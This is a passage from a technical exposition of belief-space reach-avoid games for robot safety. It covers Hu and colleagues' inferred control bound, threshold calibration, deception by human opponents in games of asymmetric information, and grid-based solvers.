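Hu and colleagues include the robot's belief in the worst-case game. They build the game from existing components (control sets, a learning rule and an Isaacs equation) and add a rule that uses this belief to determine which actions the opponent may take.

### One system for motion and belief

The designer begins with a finite list $\Theta$ of types and writes down a control set $\mathcal U^o_\theta(x)$ for each type $\theta$, which may depend on the physical state $x$. In the road example, the list contains a pedestrian, who can cross at −2 to 2 m/s, and a rider, who can cross at −8 to 0 m/s. A larger version also lists nine possible destinations, and Hu gives each one a box-shaped control set around the action that would take the person there.

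Next comes the learning. The robot receives an observation $y_t=h(x_t,u^o_t,v_t)$ of the opponent's action, where $v_t$ is bounded measurement noise, and updates its belief with the learning dynamics $f_L$. Stacking the rules for motion and learning gives a single system for the joint state $z=(x,b)$:

$$z_{t+1}=F(z_t,u^e_t,u^o_t,w_t,v_t)=\begin{bmatrix} f(x_t,u^e_t,u^o_t,w_t)\\ f_L\big(b_t,\,h(x_t,u^o_t,v_t)\big)\end{bmatrix}.$$

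Here $w_t$ is the random disturbance to the motion. This joint system includes the robot's action $u^e$, unlike that of Bajcsy and colleagues. The action appears only in the top row, so it affects the belief indirectly, by changing where everyone is when the next observation arrives. In the larger road example, which includes destinations, the joint state has 18 numbers: seven for the physical state, two for the probabilities of pedestrian and rider, and nine for the destinations.

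The learner does not have to use the control sets. Bayes' rule with bell-curve likelihoods gives every speed some probability under every type, so a robot that sees someone cross at −4 m/s still assigns some probability to that person being a pedestrian, although no pedestrian in the model can move that fast.

### The inferred control bound

The link between belief and behavior is the inferred control bound. It combines the control sets of all types that the robot currently considers likely enough:

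$$\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)=\bigcup_{\theta:\ b(\theta)\ge\epsilon_\theta}\mathcal U^o_\theta(x).$$

Suppose the designer sets the threshold $\epsilon_\theta$ to 0.2 for both types. If the robot gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.73 and "rider" 0.27, both exceed the threshold, so the analysis allows for the person crossing at any speed from −8 to 2 m/s. If another observation raises "pedestrian" to 0.88, "rider" falls to 0.12, below the threshold, and the range shrinks to −2 to 2 m/s.

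When a type passes this threshold, its whole control set is included, even actions to which the learner assigns very low probability. Bansal and colleagues instead apply their threshold to single actions.

The inference hypothesis is that the opponent's next action lies in this bound, $u^o_t\in\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z_t)$, at every step $t$. It can hold even if the robot drops the true type, as when a rider whom the robot takes for a pedestrian keeps moving at −1 m/s. The opponent also doesn't have to behave like a single type throughout, because the hypothesis applies to each action separately.

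### The belief-space Isaacs equation

With these pieces in place, the equation for the game is

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o\in\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z),\,w,\,v} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o,w,v)\big)\big\}\Big\}.$$

It has the same shape as the physical reach-avoid equation, with four changes.

| Part of the equation | Physical game | Belief-space game |
|---|---|---|
| State | $x$ | $z=(x,b)$ |
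| Dynamics | $f$, motion only | $F$, motion and learning |
| Opponent's actions | a set fixed in advance | $\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)$, which changes with the belief |
| Noise | disturbance $w$ | disturbance $w$ and measurement noise $v$ |

The two margins do not change and depend only on the physical state, because a wrong belief is not in itself an accident. Hu's 2026 paper uses a simpler version that leaves out the target and both kinds of noise.

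Each action by the opponent now both moves the person and changes the robot's belief, which determines what the opponent may do at the next step. In minimizing over $u^o$, the opponent therefore weighs an action's immediate threat against the options it keeps open for later. Likewise, in maximizing, the robot can choose an action mainly because it leads to a more informative observation.

### What the equation guarantees

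Hu and colleagues' guarantee applies if the joint state starts where $V(z)\ge 0$ and the inference hypothesis holds at every step. The robot then has a strategy that reaches the target without entering the failure set, whatever the opponent does within the bound.

They describe this as a direct consequence of ordinary reachability theory, and the safety half can be argued as follows. Reachability analysis needs a state, a rule for updating it, and a set of actions for each player. The state can include more than positions and speeds. Suppose $V(z)\ge 0$. Then $g(x)\ge 0$, so the robot has not failed. Unless it has already reached the target, it also has an action that keeps $V$ non-negative for every opponent action in $\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)$. If the opponent's real action is in that set, the next joint state again has $V\ge 0$, and the argument repeats.

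The hypothesis enters at just one point in this argument, but the argument needs it at every step. After a single action outside the bound, the value may be negative and the guarantee gone. If the value happens to remain non-negative, the guarantee starts afresh from there. (Hu's later certification method does without the hypothesis, and offers a probability of safety instead of a worst-case guarantee.)

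The theorem that Hu and colleagues cite does not quite cover their game. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014) proved it in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* for continuous time, with fixed control sets and dynamics that vary smoothly with the state. But in Hu and colleagues' game, the inferred control bound jumps whenever a probability crosses its threshold. This isn't a problem in discrete time, because the step-by-step argument above requires neither smoothness nor fixed sets.

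Reaching the target takes more care, because the equation can have several solutions. For example, suppose a car has broken down 85 m short of its target, in a spot where nobody can hit it, with a failure margin of 5. Because the car stays in place, the equation reduces to $V=\min\{5,\max\{-85,V\}\}$, which every number from −85 to 5 satisfies, although only −85 is correct. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) points out a similar ambiguity in a related equation, where certain constant functions are solutions. Working backwards from $\min\{g,\ell\}$ gives the right answer here, but correct values don't guarantee that a robot reaches its target. If waiting has no penalty, it can have the same value as driving, and a robot that breaks every tie by waiting never arrives.

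Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, remove both problems by multiplying the future value by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\ \max\big\{\ell(x),\ \gamma\max_{u^e}\min_{u^o}V\big(f(x,u^e,u^o)\big)\big\}\Big\}.$$

They prove that this equation has exactly one bounded solution, which is positive exactly on the reach-avoid set. The discount also prevents the robot from waiting forever, because its best action must raise the value by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$ at each step until it reaches the target, and the bounded margins limit how large the value can get. The uniqueness proof compares two candidate solutions over the same set of opponent actions, so it still works when that set depends on the belief. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*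 (2025) proves uniqueness in continuous time with the same kind of argument.

### A worked example of belief and bound

An illustrative calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how the bound behaves. Take an even prior, a threshold of 0.2 for both types and no measurement noise. The likelihoods are the same bell curves as before, centred on 0 m/s for the pedestrian and −4 m/s for the rider, again with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Let $r$ be the logarithm of the odds of rider over pedestrian, which is the earlier $\lambda$ with its sign reversed. An observed crossing speed $u$ then changes it to

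$$r_{t+1}=r_t-u-2.$$

The robot keeps both types as long as $r$ lies between −1.39 and 1.39. Starting from $r=0$, three possible first observations lead to three different bounds:

| Observed speed (m/s) | Change in $r$ | Probability of "rider" | Bound at the next step (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −8 to 2 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 | −2 to 2 |
| −4 | +2 | 0.881 | −8 to 0 |

When the person's speed is 0 m/s, the robot drops the "rider" hypothesis, and the analysis treats the person as a pedestrian from then on. The hypothesis can never return within the game because the remaining speed bound is −2 to 2 m/s, and the change $-u-2$ is zero or negative throughout that range. But a rider can also stand still. Suppose a rider is standing 10 m from the path of a car that needs 2 s to cross. After watching for one second, the car applies the 4 m rule for pedestrians and starts to cross. The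 rider then accelerates to 8 m/s, which is outside the assumed bound, and covers the 10 m in 1.25 s. The robot's belief in "rider" jumps from 0.119 to 0.98 as soon as it observes this, but the car is already in the rider's path.

At −4 m/s, the robot correctly rules out the pedestrian type, because no pedestrian in the model moves at that speed. But if the person stands still at the next step, $r$ returns to 0 and the probability of the pedestrian type returns to 0.5, even though the first observation had ruled it out. This makes the robot more cautious than necessary, but not less safe.

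The robot therefore loses the type it should have kept and recovers the one it could have excluded. With two types, a dropped type can return only if the bound still contains a speed that is more likely under that type than under the other. The dividing line is −2 m/s, midway between the centres, which is also the pedestrian's top speed towards the car. If both types have the same standard deviation, its value affects how quickly the robot drops a type but not where this line falls. Small changes to the model would let the robot recover the rider type. If pedestrians could run at 3 m/s, one observation at −3 m/s would raise the rider's probability from 0.119 to 0.27, which would bring the rider back into the bound. Measurement noise of 0.5 m/s would also bring the rider back, after two observations, because the opponent chooses the noise and could make −2 m/s look like −2.5 m/s.

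Hu and colleagues remark that their framework never permanently rules out a type. That is true of the robot's belief, but whether the safety analysis allows for a type's return depends on the likelihoods and control sets together. Their two-type example uses the same centres and spread for both types, so without measurement noise the rider should disappear from the analysis there too.

Destinations can return more easily, as the harsh test with the biased prior shows. The belief-space car began with the same narrow bound as the contingency car that crashed, but as the person moved, a destination across the road passed the threshold and its control set rejoined the bound. At 6 s the person broke the hypothesis by abruptly reversing towards destinations that the car had dropped. The learner adjusted quickly, and the car slowed down and got past safely. This single simulation shows that a broken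 hypothesis does not always lead to a crash.

### Comparison with robust and contingency policies

The belief-space value is never lower than the robust value. At any joint state, the inferred control bound is a subset of all the actions that any type could take, and a minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower. If both computations start from the same function, $\min\{g,\ell\}$, the belief-space result is therefore at least as high everywhere after each equation is applied once. Both equations preserve order, meaning that a higher value at the next step never produces a lower value now, so the inequality holds after every further application. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, use the same reasoning to derive a lower bound on the value of a related planner.

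The inequality holds however bad the learner is, so a higher value does not always mean a safer robot. In the worked example, once the car has seen a rider stand still, the belief-space value for a committed 2 s crossing is the distance minus 4 m. If the person were known to be a rider, the value would be the distance minus 16 m. The extra 12 m exists only if the inference hypothesis holds.

When the hypothesis does hold, the robot gains from being able to react. Suppose a car will cross the person's line in 2 s, either 1.5 m from the person on the positive side or 3 m away on the negative side, and can watch for one second before choosing. The example again uses illustrative numbers, and it ignores the widths of the car and the person. The robust analysis finds no safe plan. If the person stands still for the first second, they could be anywhere from 8 m on the negative side to 2 m on the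 positive side one second later, and that range covers both crossing points.

The belief-space analysis finds that the car can always get through:

- If the person stands still, moves in the positive direction, or moves in the negative direction at less than about 0.6 m/s, the car drops the rider. A pedestrian can't reach the point at −3 m in the second that remains.
- If they move in the negative direction at 0.6 to 3.4 m/s, the car keeps both types. But by moving they have opened up the positive side, and neither type can get back to 1.5 m in time.
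- If they move faster than that, the car drops the pedestrian, and a rider cannot reverse.

The opponent can stay ambiguous only by moving out of the way. An analysis that ignores learning can't find this plan, because it lets the opponent stand still like a pedestrian and then charge at a speed only a rider can reach.

No such ordering holds against the contingency policy, which comes from analysing the game with the current list of types held fixed. In the two-point example, it starts with both types and gives the same result as the robust policy, so the belief-space value is higher.

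Once the robot has dropped a type, the belief-space analysis can instead be more cautious than the contingency policy, because it accounts for the type's possible return. Hu and colleagues present this as a main advantage of their method. Suppose the car has just observed −4 m/s, dropped the pedestrian type, and committed to a 2 s crossing. The person is now a distance $d$ away, on the side from which only positive speeds lead towards the car. The contingency policy guards only against a rider, who can't approach from there, so it computes a margin of $d$. The belief-space opponent stands still for one second, which restores the pedestrian type, and then approaches at 2 m/s, leaving a margin of $d-2$. The robust value is $d-4$.

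### Choosing the threshold

At a threshold of zero, every type always counts, and the belief-space game becomes the robust game. The whole advantage over the robust policy therefore depends on the inference hypothesis. Lowering the threshold can only enlarge the bound, so it makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy but cannot raise the value.

The threshold also has an upper limit. If $K$ types share a threshold above $1/K$, a uniform belief leaves no type in the bound. The opponent then has no permitted action, and because the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, every state outside the failure set counts as safe in the equation. The threshold can therefore be at most 0.5 for two types and 0.11 for nine destinations. Hu and colleagues use 0.2 and 0.05, which are within these limits. If the thresholds differ between types, their sum must be at most one.

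Separate thresholds let the designer keep a dangerous type under consideration slightly longer. In the worked example, with a threshold of 0.02 for the rider, the car takes two seconds instead of one to rule out that type for someone who stands still. If the car observed ten times a second and treated each reading as independent evidence, the same change would add only a tenth of a second. Each new reading of a person who hasn't moved provides little new evidence, so correcting the likelihoods may improve safety more than lowering the threshold.

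Hu and colleagues suggest two sources for the threshold: tests of the learner on a large dataset, or a "contract" in which another part of the robot's software promises a certain reliability. They do not spell out the first procedure, but the definition of the hypothesis suggests one. For each recorded interaction, run the learner and compute

$$s=\min_t\ \max\big\{\,b_t(\theta):\ u^o_t\in\mathcal U^o_\theta(x_t)\,\big\}.$$

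The inner maximum is the highest probability that the robot gave to any type able to produce the person's next action. The outer minimum takes the lowest of these probabilities over the interaction. The hypothesis holds throughout the interaction exactly when the common threshold is at most $s$. The recordings don't need labels for the person's true type, since only the actions matter. With 999 recordings, a designer who sets the threshold to the tenth-smallest score can expect the next interaction to break the hypothesis with probability at most 1%. If an action fits no type, the score is zero, and the designer can fix this by widening the control sets.

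The 1% figure uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound future ones. Hu recommends it as an optional check on the learner. The method requires the next interaction to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. This is hard to ensure because a new threshold changes how the robot drives, and people may respond differently, so the designer would have to collect new data after each substantial change.

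The figure is also an average over people like those in the recordings, whereas a deliberate opponent looks for the learner's weak points. In 20,000 simulated trials against an opponent trained to cause failures, Hu counted 475 (2.4%) that violated the hypothesis. A standard binomial bound puts the underlying rate below about 2.9% with 99.999% confidence, but only for that opponent and that learner. On Hu and colleagues' small grid problem, violating the hypothesis raised the failure rate from zero to 3.3%, even with a nearly exact policy.

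A single threshold for the whole road may also be too crude. Hu proposes lowering it in regions where inference is accurate and uncertainty is low. A low threshold has little downside there, since the wrong types fall below it anyway, but the robot needs its protection more where inference is poor.

Ganguly and Křetínský avoid the sharp cutoff. Their planner predicts the next state by averaging over the types, then lets an adversary shift that prediction by an amount proportional to the belief's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is largest for a uniform belief and zero for a certain one. The adversary therefore weakens gradually as the robot learns. In their example, an agent can sprint across a bridge, which is fatal if the environment is hostile, or crawl across safely for less reward. It sprints once it is 98.3% sure that the environment is benign. An agent that maximised its expected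 reward would switch at the same point, because the adversary's effects on the two actions cancel, so the example doesn't show that the extra caution improves the decision.

The method also protects expected reward, whereas Hu and colleagues want the robot never to enter the failure set. Like theirs, it is weak when the learner is confidently wrong. For the rider who stands still, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.37 after one second and to 0.02 after three, when the adversary has almost no power left.

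### Is the assumption about the person or the robot?

Hu and colleagues describe the inference hypothesis's restriction on a person's options as "not causal, but inferential". Read literally, the hypothesis is strange because it seems to make those options depend on what a robot thinks of the person, who may not even know that the robot is there. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts out convinced that people do not cross highways. This belief does not stop anyone from crossing, but by the time someone begins to cross, the robot should have seen enough evidence to change its mind.

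Two robots could watch the same person from the same place, one with a prior of 0.01 that the person will cross and the other with a prior of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, the first robot's hypothesis rules out crossing at the next step and the second's permits it. If the person crosses, the first hypothesis was false, even though the person's abilities were the same in both cases. The hypothesis is therefore a claim about how good the robot's learning is, as Hu and colleagues intend. Bajcsy and colleagues' restriction was a claim about the person, because they permitted the actions that were likely enough under the person's true type.

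The claim's truth depends on whether dangerous actions come with a warning. Someone who means to cross a highway usually has to walk to the edge first, and the robot can learn from that. But the speed of a rider waiting at the kerb gives no warning, and the longer the rider stands still, the more confident the robot becomes in the wrong answer. A camera that could recognise the Segway would solve this problem, while lowering the threshold would only delay it.

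The harder problem is that the Isaacs equation treats the restriction as causal. When the belief in "rider" falls below the threshold, the opponent in the game can no longer move at 8 m/s. The robot plays the best response to that game, so it benefits from producing observations that lower the belief, whether or not they are good evidence. Suppose the car edges forward into the person's way and the person stops. The learner measures 0 m/s and drops the "rider" hypothesis, and the car proceeds under the 4 m rule. But a rider would also have stopped because the car was in the way.

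A likelihood that accounted for the car's position would avoid this mistake. The general form $P(u^o\mid x;\theta)$ allows for one, but the bell curves in the road example depend only on the person's speed. For the assumption to remain purely inferential, the learner has to stay reliable in the situations that the robot's own strategy creates, so the designer has to test the learner on interactions with a robot already using that strategy.

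## Deciding what the opponent knows and how it may deceive

In the belief-space game, the robot's belief limits what the opponent may do. An opponent that knows this belief can therefore choose actions that preserve its later options. Hu and colleagues assume that the opponent knows the belief exactly.

### An opponent that sees the belief

The opponent in the belief-space Isaacs equation knows the joint state $z=(x,b)$, which includes every probability in the robot's belief. It also knows the learning dynamics that update those probabilities, and it sees the robot's current action before choosing its own.

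This opponent has no true type. The symbol $\theta$ appears in the equation only through the belief and the control sets, so the opponent can switch from one step to the next between the types still in the inferred control bound. For example, if the illustrative learner from before starts from an even prior, the person could move at −3 m/s, which only a rider can do, and then at 0.3 m/s, which only a pedestrian can do. The robot's belief in "rider" would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 and then fall to 0.21, so both types would stay in the bound.

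### A trial of alternating motions

Hu and colleagues describe a simulated run in which the person behaves much like this. The car and the person follow policies trained against each other, and the car starts with a uniform belief about the person's type. For the first 4.4 s, as the car approaches, the person alternates between pedestrian and Segway motions to hide their type. The car then deliberately turns left. The person moves the same way in response, against the rider's direction of travel, revealing that they are a pedestrian. A pedestrian comes back far more slowly than a rider could, so the car turns right and passes safely in front of them.

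The illustrative learner shows why the turn puts pressure on the person. Let $s_n$ be how far the person has moved after $n$ seconds, in metres, with negative values in the rider's direction. Adding up the updates from an even prior gives the log-odds of "rider" over "pedestrian":

$$r_n=-(s_n+2n).$$

Both types stay in the bound while $r_n$ lies between −1.39 and 1.39. To hide their type, the person must stay within 1.39 m of an imaginary point that moves in the rider's direction at 2 m/s. They can do this by alternating between faster and slower motions. But if the car heads for the other side, the person must either stay near the moving point and let the car past, or leave it and reveal their type.

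### Why nobody has to program the deception

The failure and target margins depend only on the physical state, so confusing the robot does not directly benefit the opponent. It helps only by leaving the opponent more actions for later, which can lower the margin the robot can guarantee.

The earlier car with two possible crossing points illustrates this. It could always get through when the points were 1.5 m from the person on the positive side and 3 m on the negative side. If the positive point is only 1 m away, the result depends on how the person moves in the first second, while the car is still watching:

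| Speed in the first second (m/s) | Belief in "rider" | Types in the bound | Positions within reach at 2 s (m) | Safe crossing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | pedestrian | −2 to 2 | −3 m |
| −0.8 | 0.23 | both | −8.8 to 1.2 | none |
| −2 | 0.50 | both | −10 to 0 | 1 m |
| −4 | 0.88 | rider | −12 to −4 | both |

Only speeds between about −0.6 and −1 m/s defeat the car. The minimum in the Isaacs equation selects these speeds because they lead to the joint states with the lowest value. An opponent rewarded only for ambiguity would choose −2 m/s, which keeps the belief at exactly 0.5, and the car would pass safely on the positive side.

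*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) uses the term "purposeful deception" for misleading behavior that arises because it improves a player's result. In its example, a defender sometimes guards a decoy to make the attacker indifferent between two targets. *Desensitization and Deception in Differential Games with Asymmetric Information* (Comandur, Vechalapu and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards deception explicitly, giving an evader the payoff $\alpha_o\mathcal J+\alpha_d\mathcal D$. The first term rewards avoiding capture, and the second rewards luring the pursuer into an obstacle whose true speed the pursuer doesn't know. The designer has to choose the two weights, which the belief-space game doesn't need.

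The car's left turn comes from the maximum in the same equation, which scores the turn by the worst reply it could provoke, including replies that keep the person's type hidden. A probe is therefore worth making only if the car can cope with a person who refuses to reveal anything.

### Games in which nature fixes the type

Game theorists usually model hidden types differently. The standard theory began with research on arms-control negotiations that Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns did between 1965 and 1968, later collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. In their model, the type is drawn at random from probabilities that both players know, and it never changes. Only one player is told the type, and the other has to learn it from what that player does.

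*Differential games with asymmetric information* (Cardaliaguet, 2006) extended the theory to players who move continuously through space. Cardaliaguet describes the informed player's basic difficulty as being that using its information reveals at least part of it, which the other player can then exploit. The informed player can limit the damage by choosing its actions at random, with different probabilities for each type.

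*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives a small example in which this works better than revealing everything or nothing. The table shows the uninformed player's payoffs, with the signs reversed so that the informed player minimises. The informed player chooses the row and the other chooses the column. They play the game many times with the same type, and both care about their long-run average payoff.

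| Type and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, Top | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Type 1, Bottom | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| Type 2, Top | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Type 2, Bottom | 0 | −4 | −2 |

Suppose each type has probability 0.5. If the informed player reveals the type, the uninformed player picks Middle against type 1 or Left against type 2 and gets 0. If the informed player ignores its information, the uninformed player can play Right and get an average of 0. But the informed player can limit the uninformed player's payoff to −1 by revealing only part of what it knows.

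To do this it splits the belief in type 1 from 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.75, each with probability one half. Let $p_i$ be the present probability of type $i$, $\lambda^k$ the overall probability of action $k$, and $p_i^k$ the belief that the action should produce. Type $i$ must then play action $k$ with probability

$$P(k\mid i)=\frac{\lambda^k\,p_i^k}{p_i}.$$

Type 1 therefore plays Bottom with probability $0.5\times0.25/0.5=0.25$ and Top with probability 0.75. Type 2 plays Bottom with probability 0.75 and Top with probability 0.25. The informed player draws a row once and keeps it. If the uninformed player sees Top, Bayes' rule gives type 1 a probability of 0.75, and the three columns are worth −3, −1 and −1. If it sees Bottom, they are worth −1, −3 and −1. Its best payoff is −1 in either case.

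### Why the value is convex in the belief

Splitting also determines the shape of the value function. Suppose the informed player, who minimises, can hold the value to $V(x,p^a)$ when the belief is $p^a$ and to $V(x,p^b)$ when it is $p^b$. At any belief between them, $p=\lambda p^a+(1-\lambda)p^b$, it can randomise so that the belief moves to $p^a$ with probability $\lambda$ and to $p^b$ otherwise. Hence

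$$V(x,p)\le\lambda V(x,p^a)+(1-\lambda)V(x,p^b).$$

This means the value is convex in the belief, so its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. In Renault's example, the value at $p=0.5$ is 0 if the player reveals nothing. The line between the values at 0.25 and 0.75 passes through −1 there, so splitting is better.

Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, compute the value backwards in time. Leaving out running costs, each step is

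$$V(t,x,p)=\operatorname{Vex}_p\Big\{\min_u\max_v V\big(t+\tau,\ x+\tau f(x,u,v),\ p\big)\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the informed player's action, $v$ the other player's and $\tau$ the length of the step. The part in braces is the value if the informed player reveals nothing during the step, so $p$ stays the same. $\operatorname{Vex}_p$ replaces that function with the highest convex function that never exceeds it. Where this lowers the value, the informed player should split the belief. It never needs to randomise over more actions than there are types.

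When players are moving, the best time to reveal private information depends on where everyone is. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, study two players heading for a target whose location only one of them knows. Until a critical time, the informed player moves as if it didn't know the location, and then it heads for the true target. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, find similar behavior in a simulated American football play with 22 players. For the first half-second, the attacking team hides whether it will run or throw.

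The 2024 paper adds states that a player must avoid, which brings it closer to robot safety. However, the informed player must avoid these states, while the uninformed player tries to force a violation. In the road example the roles are reversed, because the uninformed car must avoid a collision.

### Hiding a capability

The types in these games differ in what they want, whereas a pedestrian and a rider differ in what they can do. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, study hidden capabilities in games with linear motion and quadratic costs. They show that any equilibrium in their setting has two phases. Both types at first produce exactly the same motion, so the other player learns nothing. At a revelation time $s$ they separate, and from then on both players act with full information. The informed player, who maximises here, chooses $s$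 to maximise

$$\bar J(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\int_0^{s} g\,dt\Big]+\sum_k\pi_k V_k\big(s,x(s)\big),$$

where $g$ is the running cost, $\pi_k$ the prior probability of type $k$ and $V_k$ the value of the full-information game for that type.

One application is a 10 s pursuit in which each type of evader moves 1.5 times as effectively along one axis, and the pursuer doesn't know which type it faces. The pursuer starts with far more control than the evader, but the evader has more after about 5 s. The evader does best to hide its type early, while the pursuer has more control, and use its stronger axis later. The more abruptly the advantage shifts, the closer the best time to reveal its type is to 5 s.

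The calculation identifies candidate equilibria but does not prove that one exists. The evader also adopts the plan before learning its own type, and once it knows, it may do better by breaking the plan.

### How the two formulations differ

| | Belief-space game | One-sided information game |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's type | May change at every step, within the inferred control bound | Nature draws it once and it never changes |
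| Belief rule | The designer fixes it in advance | It must match the opponent's equilibrium strategy |
| Opponent's best play | A definite action in each situation | Often random, with odds that depend on the type |
| Result | The margin in the worst case | The average over types and random choices |

The belief rule accounts for much of the difference. Renault points out that the uninformed player can calculate the correct belief only if it knows the informed player's strategy. Suppose both types in the table of crossing points would choose −0.8 m/s. Observing that speed then reveals nothing about the type, so the correct belief in "rider" stays at 0.5. But the fixed learner lowers its belief to 0.23 because it assumes speeds follow bell curves. The belief-space guarantee can hold despite this error, since it depends only on which types pass the threshold.

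A fixed rule gives an answer for every observation. In an equilibrium model, the analyst must also decide what the uninformed player should believe after a motion that neither type was supposed to make. Milzman and Maity avoid this problem by restricting the evader's strategies.

In *Deception in Differential Games*, Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work for giving the observer a fixed estimator and often making the observer too naive to suspect deception. Hu and colleagues' learner is also fixed and doesn't account for deception. But the robot's policy accounts for the learner's weaknesses, because the Isaacs equation covers every way the opponent could steer the belief within the bound.

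Because the rule is fixed, the belief-space opponent also gains nothing by randomising. Each action changes the learner's belief in the same way however the opponent chose it, and the average value over several actions cannot be lower than the value of the worst one. The value therefore doesn't have to be convex in the belief. For a car committed to a 2 s crossing with a person $d$ metres away, the value is $d-4$ when the belief in "rider" is 0 or 0.1, but $d-16$ when it is 0.2. Convexity would require the value at 0.1 to be at most $d-10$, the average of the values at 0 and 0.2.

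Worst-case and expected-payoff results also mean different things. After a first second at −0.8 m/s, neither crossing point is safe in the worst-case analysis. In an expected-payoff analysis, if both types are equally likely, each point leads to a collision at most half the time. That result is useful for choosing the less dangerous point, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

### People who keep to one type

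Real people don't change from pedestrian to rider between steps. The belief-space guarantee still covers them whenever the inference hypothesis holds. Suppose the person's true type is $\theta^*$ and they always act within its control set. As long as the robot gives that type at least the threshold probability,

$$u^o_t\in\mathcal U^o_{\theta^*}(x_t)\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z_t).$$

The Isaacs equation therefore already allows every sequence of actions such a person can produce. This holds whether or not they randomise, whatever they know about the robot, and however common their type is.

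A person with a fixed type can still deceive the robot, but has fewer ways to do it. Shishika and colleagues study a turret that must turn to face two attackers of unknown top speed before they reach it. Fast attackers can hide their speed by using only motions that slow attackers could also make, and by choosing among those motions as slow attackers would. On the road, the speeds available to both types range from −2 to 0 m/s.

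The analysis has to be more cautious if the opponent can switch types. In the earlier example of a car that commits to crossing after seeing someone move at −4 m/s, the belief-space analysis gives up 2 m of margin in case the person later comes back like a pedestrian. This couldn't happen if types were fixed, because only a rider can move at −4 m/s, so the person would have to remain a rider.

A designer could recover those 2 m by giving each type zero likelihood for actions outside its control set. One action at −4 m/s would then permanently rule out the pedestrian type. But a pedestrian who lunged at −2.1 m/s, just above the modelled limit, would also be ruled out, and the car would be unprepared if they stepped back. The bell curves keep both types in the bound after the lunge, so the analysis covers the step back too. The extra caution protects against this kind of modelling error as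 well as deception.

### Do pedestrians scheme?

One objection is that people crossing a road rarely try to mislead a car, and hardly any could know its belief precisely. Planning for someone who does both may make the car wait unnecessarily.

The guarantee concerns people's actions, whatever their motives. A rider keeping pace with a friend on foot looks like a pedestrian. Someone who starts, hesitates and turns back can produce the same confusing observations as a person hiding their type. The learner may also make a mistake at a bad moment. The worst-case opponent covers all of these cases, provided the resulting actions stay within the inferred control bound.

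This answers the objection as far as safety is concerned, but it doesn't address the loss of efficiency. In the table of crossing points, a person defeats the car only by moving at the right speed in the first second and then heading for whichever point the car chooses. An ordinary pedestrian might do this very rarely. The worst-case analysis doesn't estimate how often it happens, so the car must treat the situation as unsafe however rare it is.

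A learned adversary is also only an approximation of the worst opponent defined by the equation. Hu argues that testing against a highly exploitative opponent is useful because milder people should usually cause no more failures. This is reasonable but has not been proved. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the most-likely-type and contingency policies failed more often against people walking somewhat erratically to a goal than against an adversary trained without access to the robot's belief. That adversary had learned to attack a robust car, so it was probably not the worst opponent for a car that relied on its belief.

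## Solving the game with grids and adversarial reinforcement learning

A computer can solve small versions of the belief-space Isaacs equation almost exactly on a grid. For larger versions, including the full road example, researchers give up the guarantee and train neural networks to approximate the solution.

### Solving the equation on a grid

Hu and colleagues reduced the road example to five numbers so that it would fit on a grid. Three describe the car, one gives the person's position, and the last is the probability that the person is a pedestrian. One number is enough for the position because the person can now move only along a fixed line across the road.

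A grid solver stores one value for each combination of physical state and belief on a grid with a chosen spacing. It applies the Isaacs equation backwards in time, sweeping the grid once per time step. At each point it tries every robot action and, for each one, every opponent action that the inferred control bound permits at that point's belief. The motion model gives the next physical state and Bayes' rule gives the next belief. The resulting point rarely falls on the grid, so the solver interpolates between the stored values around it.

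Interpolation causes errors, particularly near the belief threshold. For the car committed to a 2 s crossing, the true value drops from $d-4$ to $d-16$ when the belief in "rider" reaches 0.2. A solver with grid points at 0.19 and 0.21 would return $d-10$ at a belief of 0.2, which overstates the margin by 6 m. A finer grid narrows the range of beliefs where this happens but needs more memory.

Memory limits the grid method. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) solved a race-car problem with five state variables on a grid of about 91 million values, or roughly 39 points per variable, which took up 0.7 GB. At the same spacing, a sixth variable would raise the total to 28 GB, and the road example with eight variables would need about 40 TB. The version with 18 variables would need some $4\times10^{28}$ values. Two of the 18 are redundant because probabilities add up to one, but the grid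 would still be far too large to store without them.

In their tutorial on safety certificates, Wang and colleagues recommend grids for systems with few state variables and known equations of motion, since no other method they cover comes closer to the largest possible safe set. Engineers can sometimes split a larger system into smaller pieces, but this takes extra design work. The tutorial recommends reinforcement learning for systems that engineers can only simulate. A robot's learning algorithm may well be such a system, because it can be a large program with no convenient formula for the robot's next belief.

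### The test in five dimensions

Hu and colleagues computed all four policies on the grid at the same resolution and tested each in the same 1,000 random scenarios, which varied the starting state, the prior belief and the person's true type. In one set of runs, the person stayed within the inferred control bound, with a threshold of 0.2. In a second set, the person could also use actions from types that the car assigned a probability as low as 0.05, which violated the inference hypothesis.

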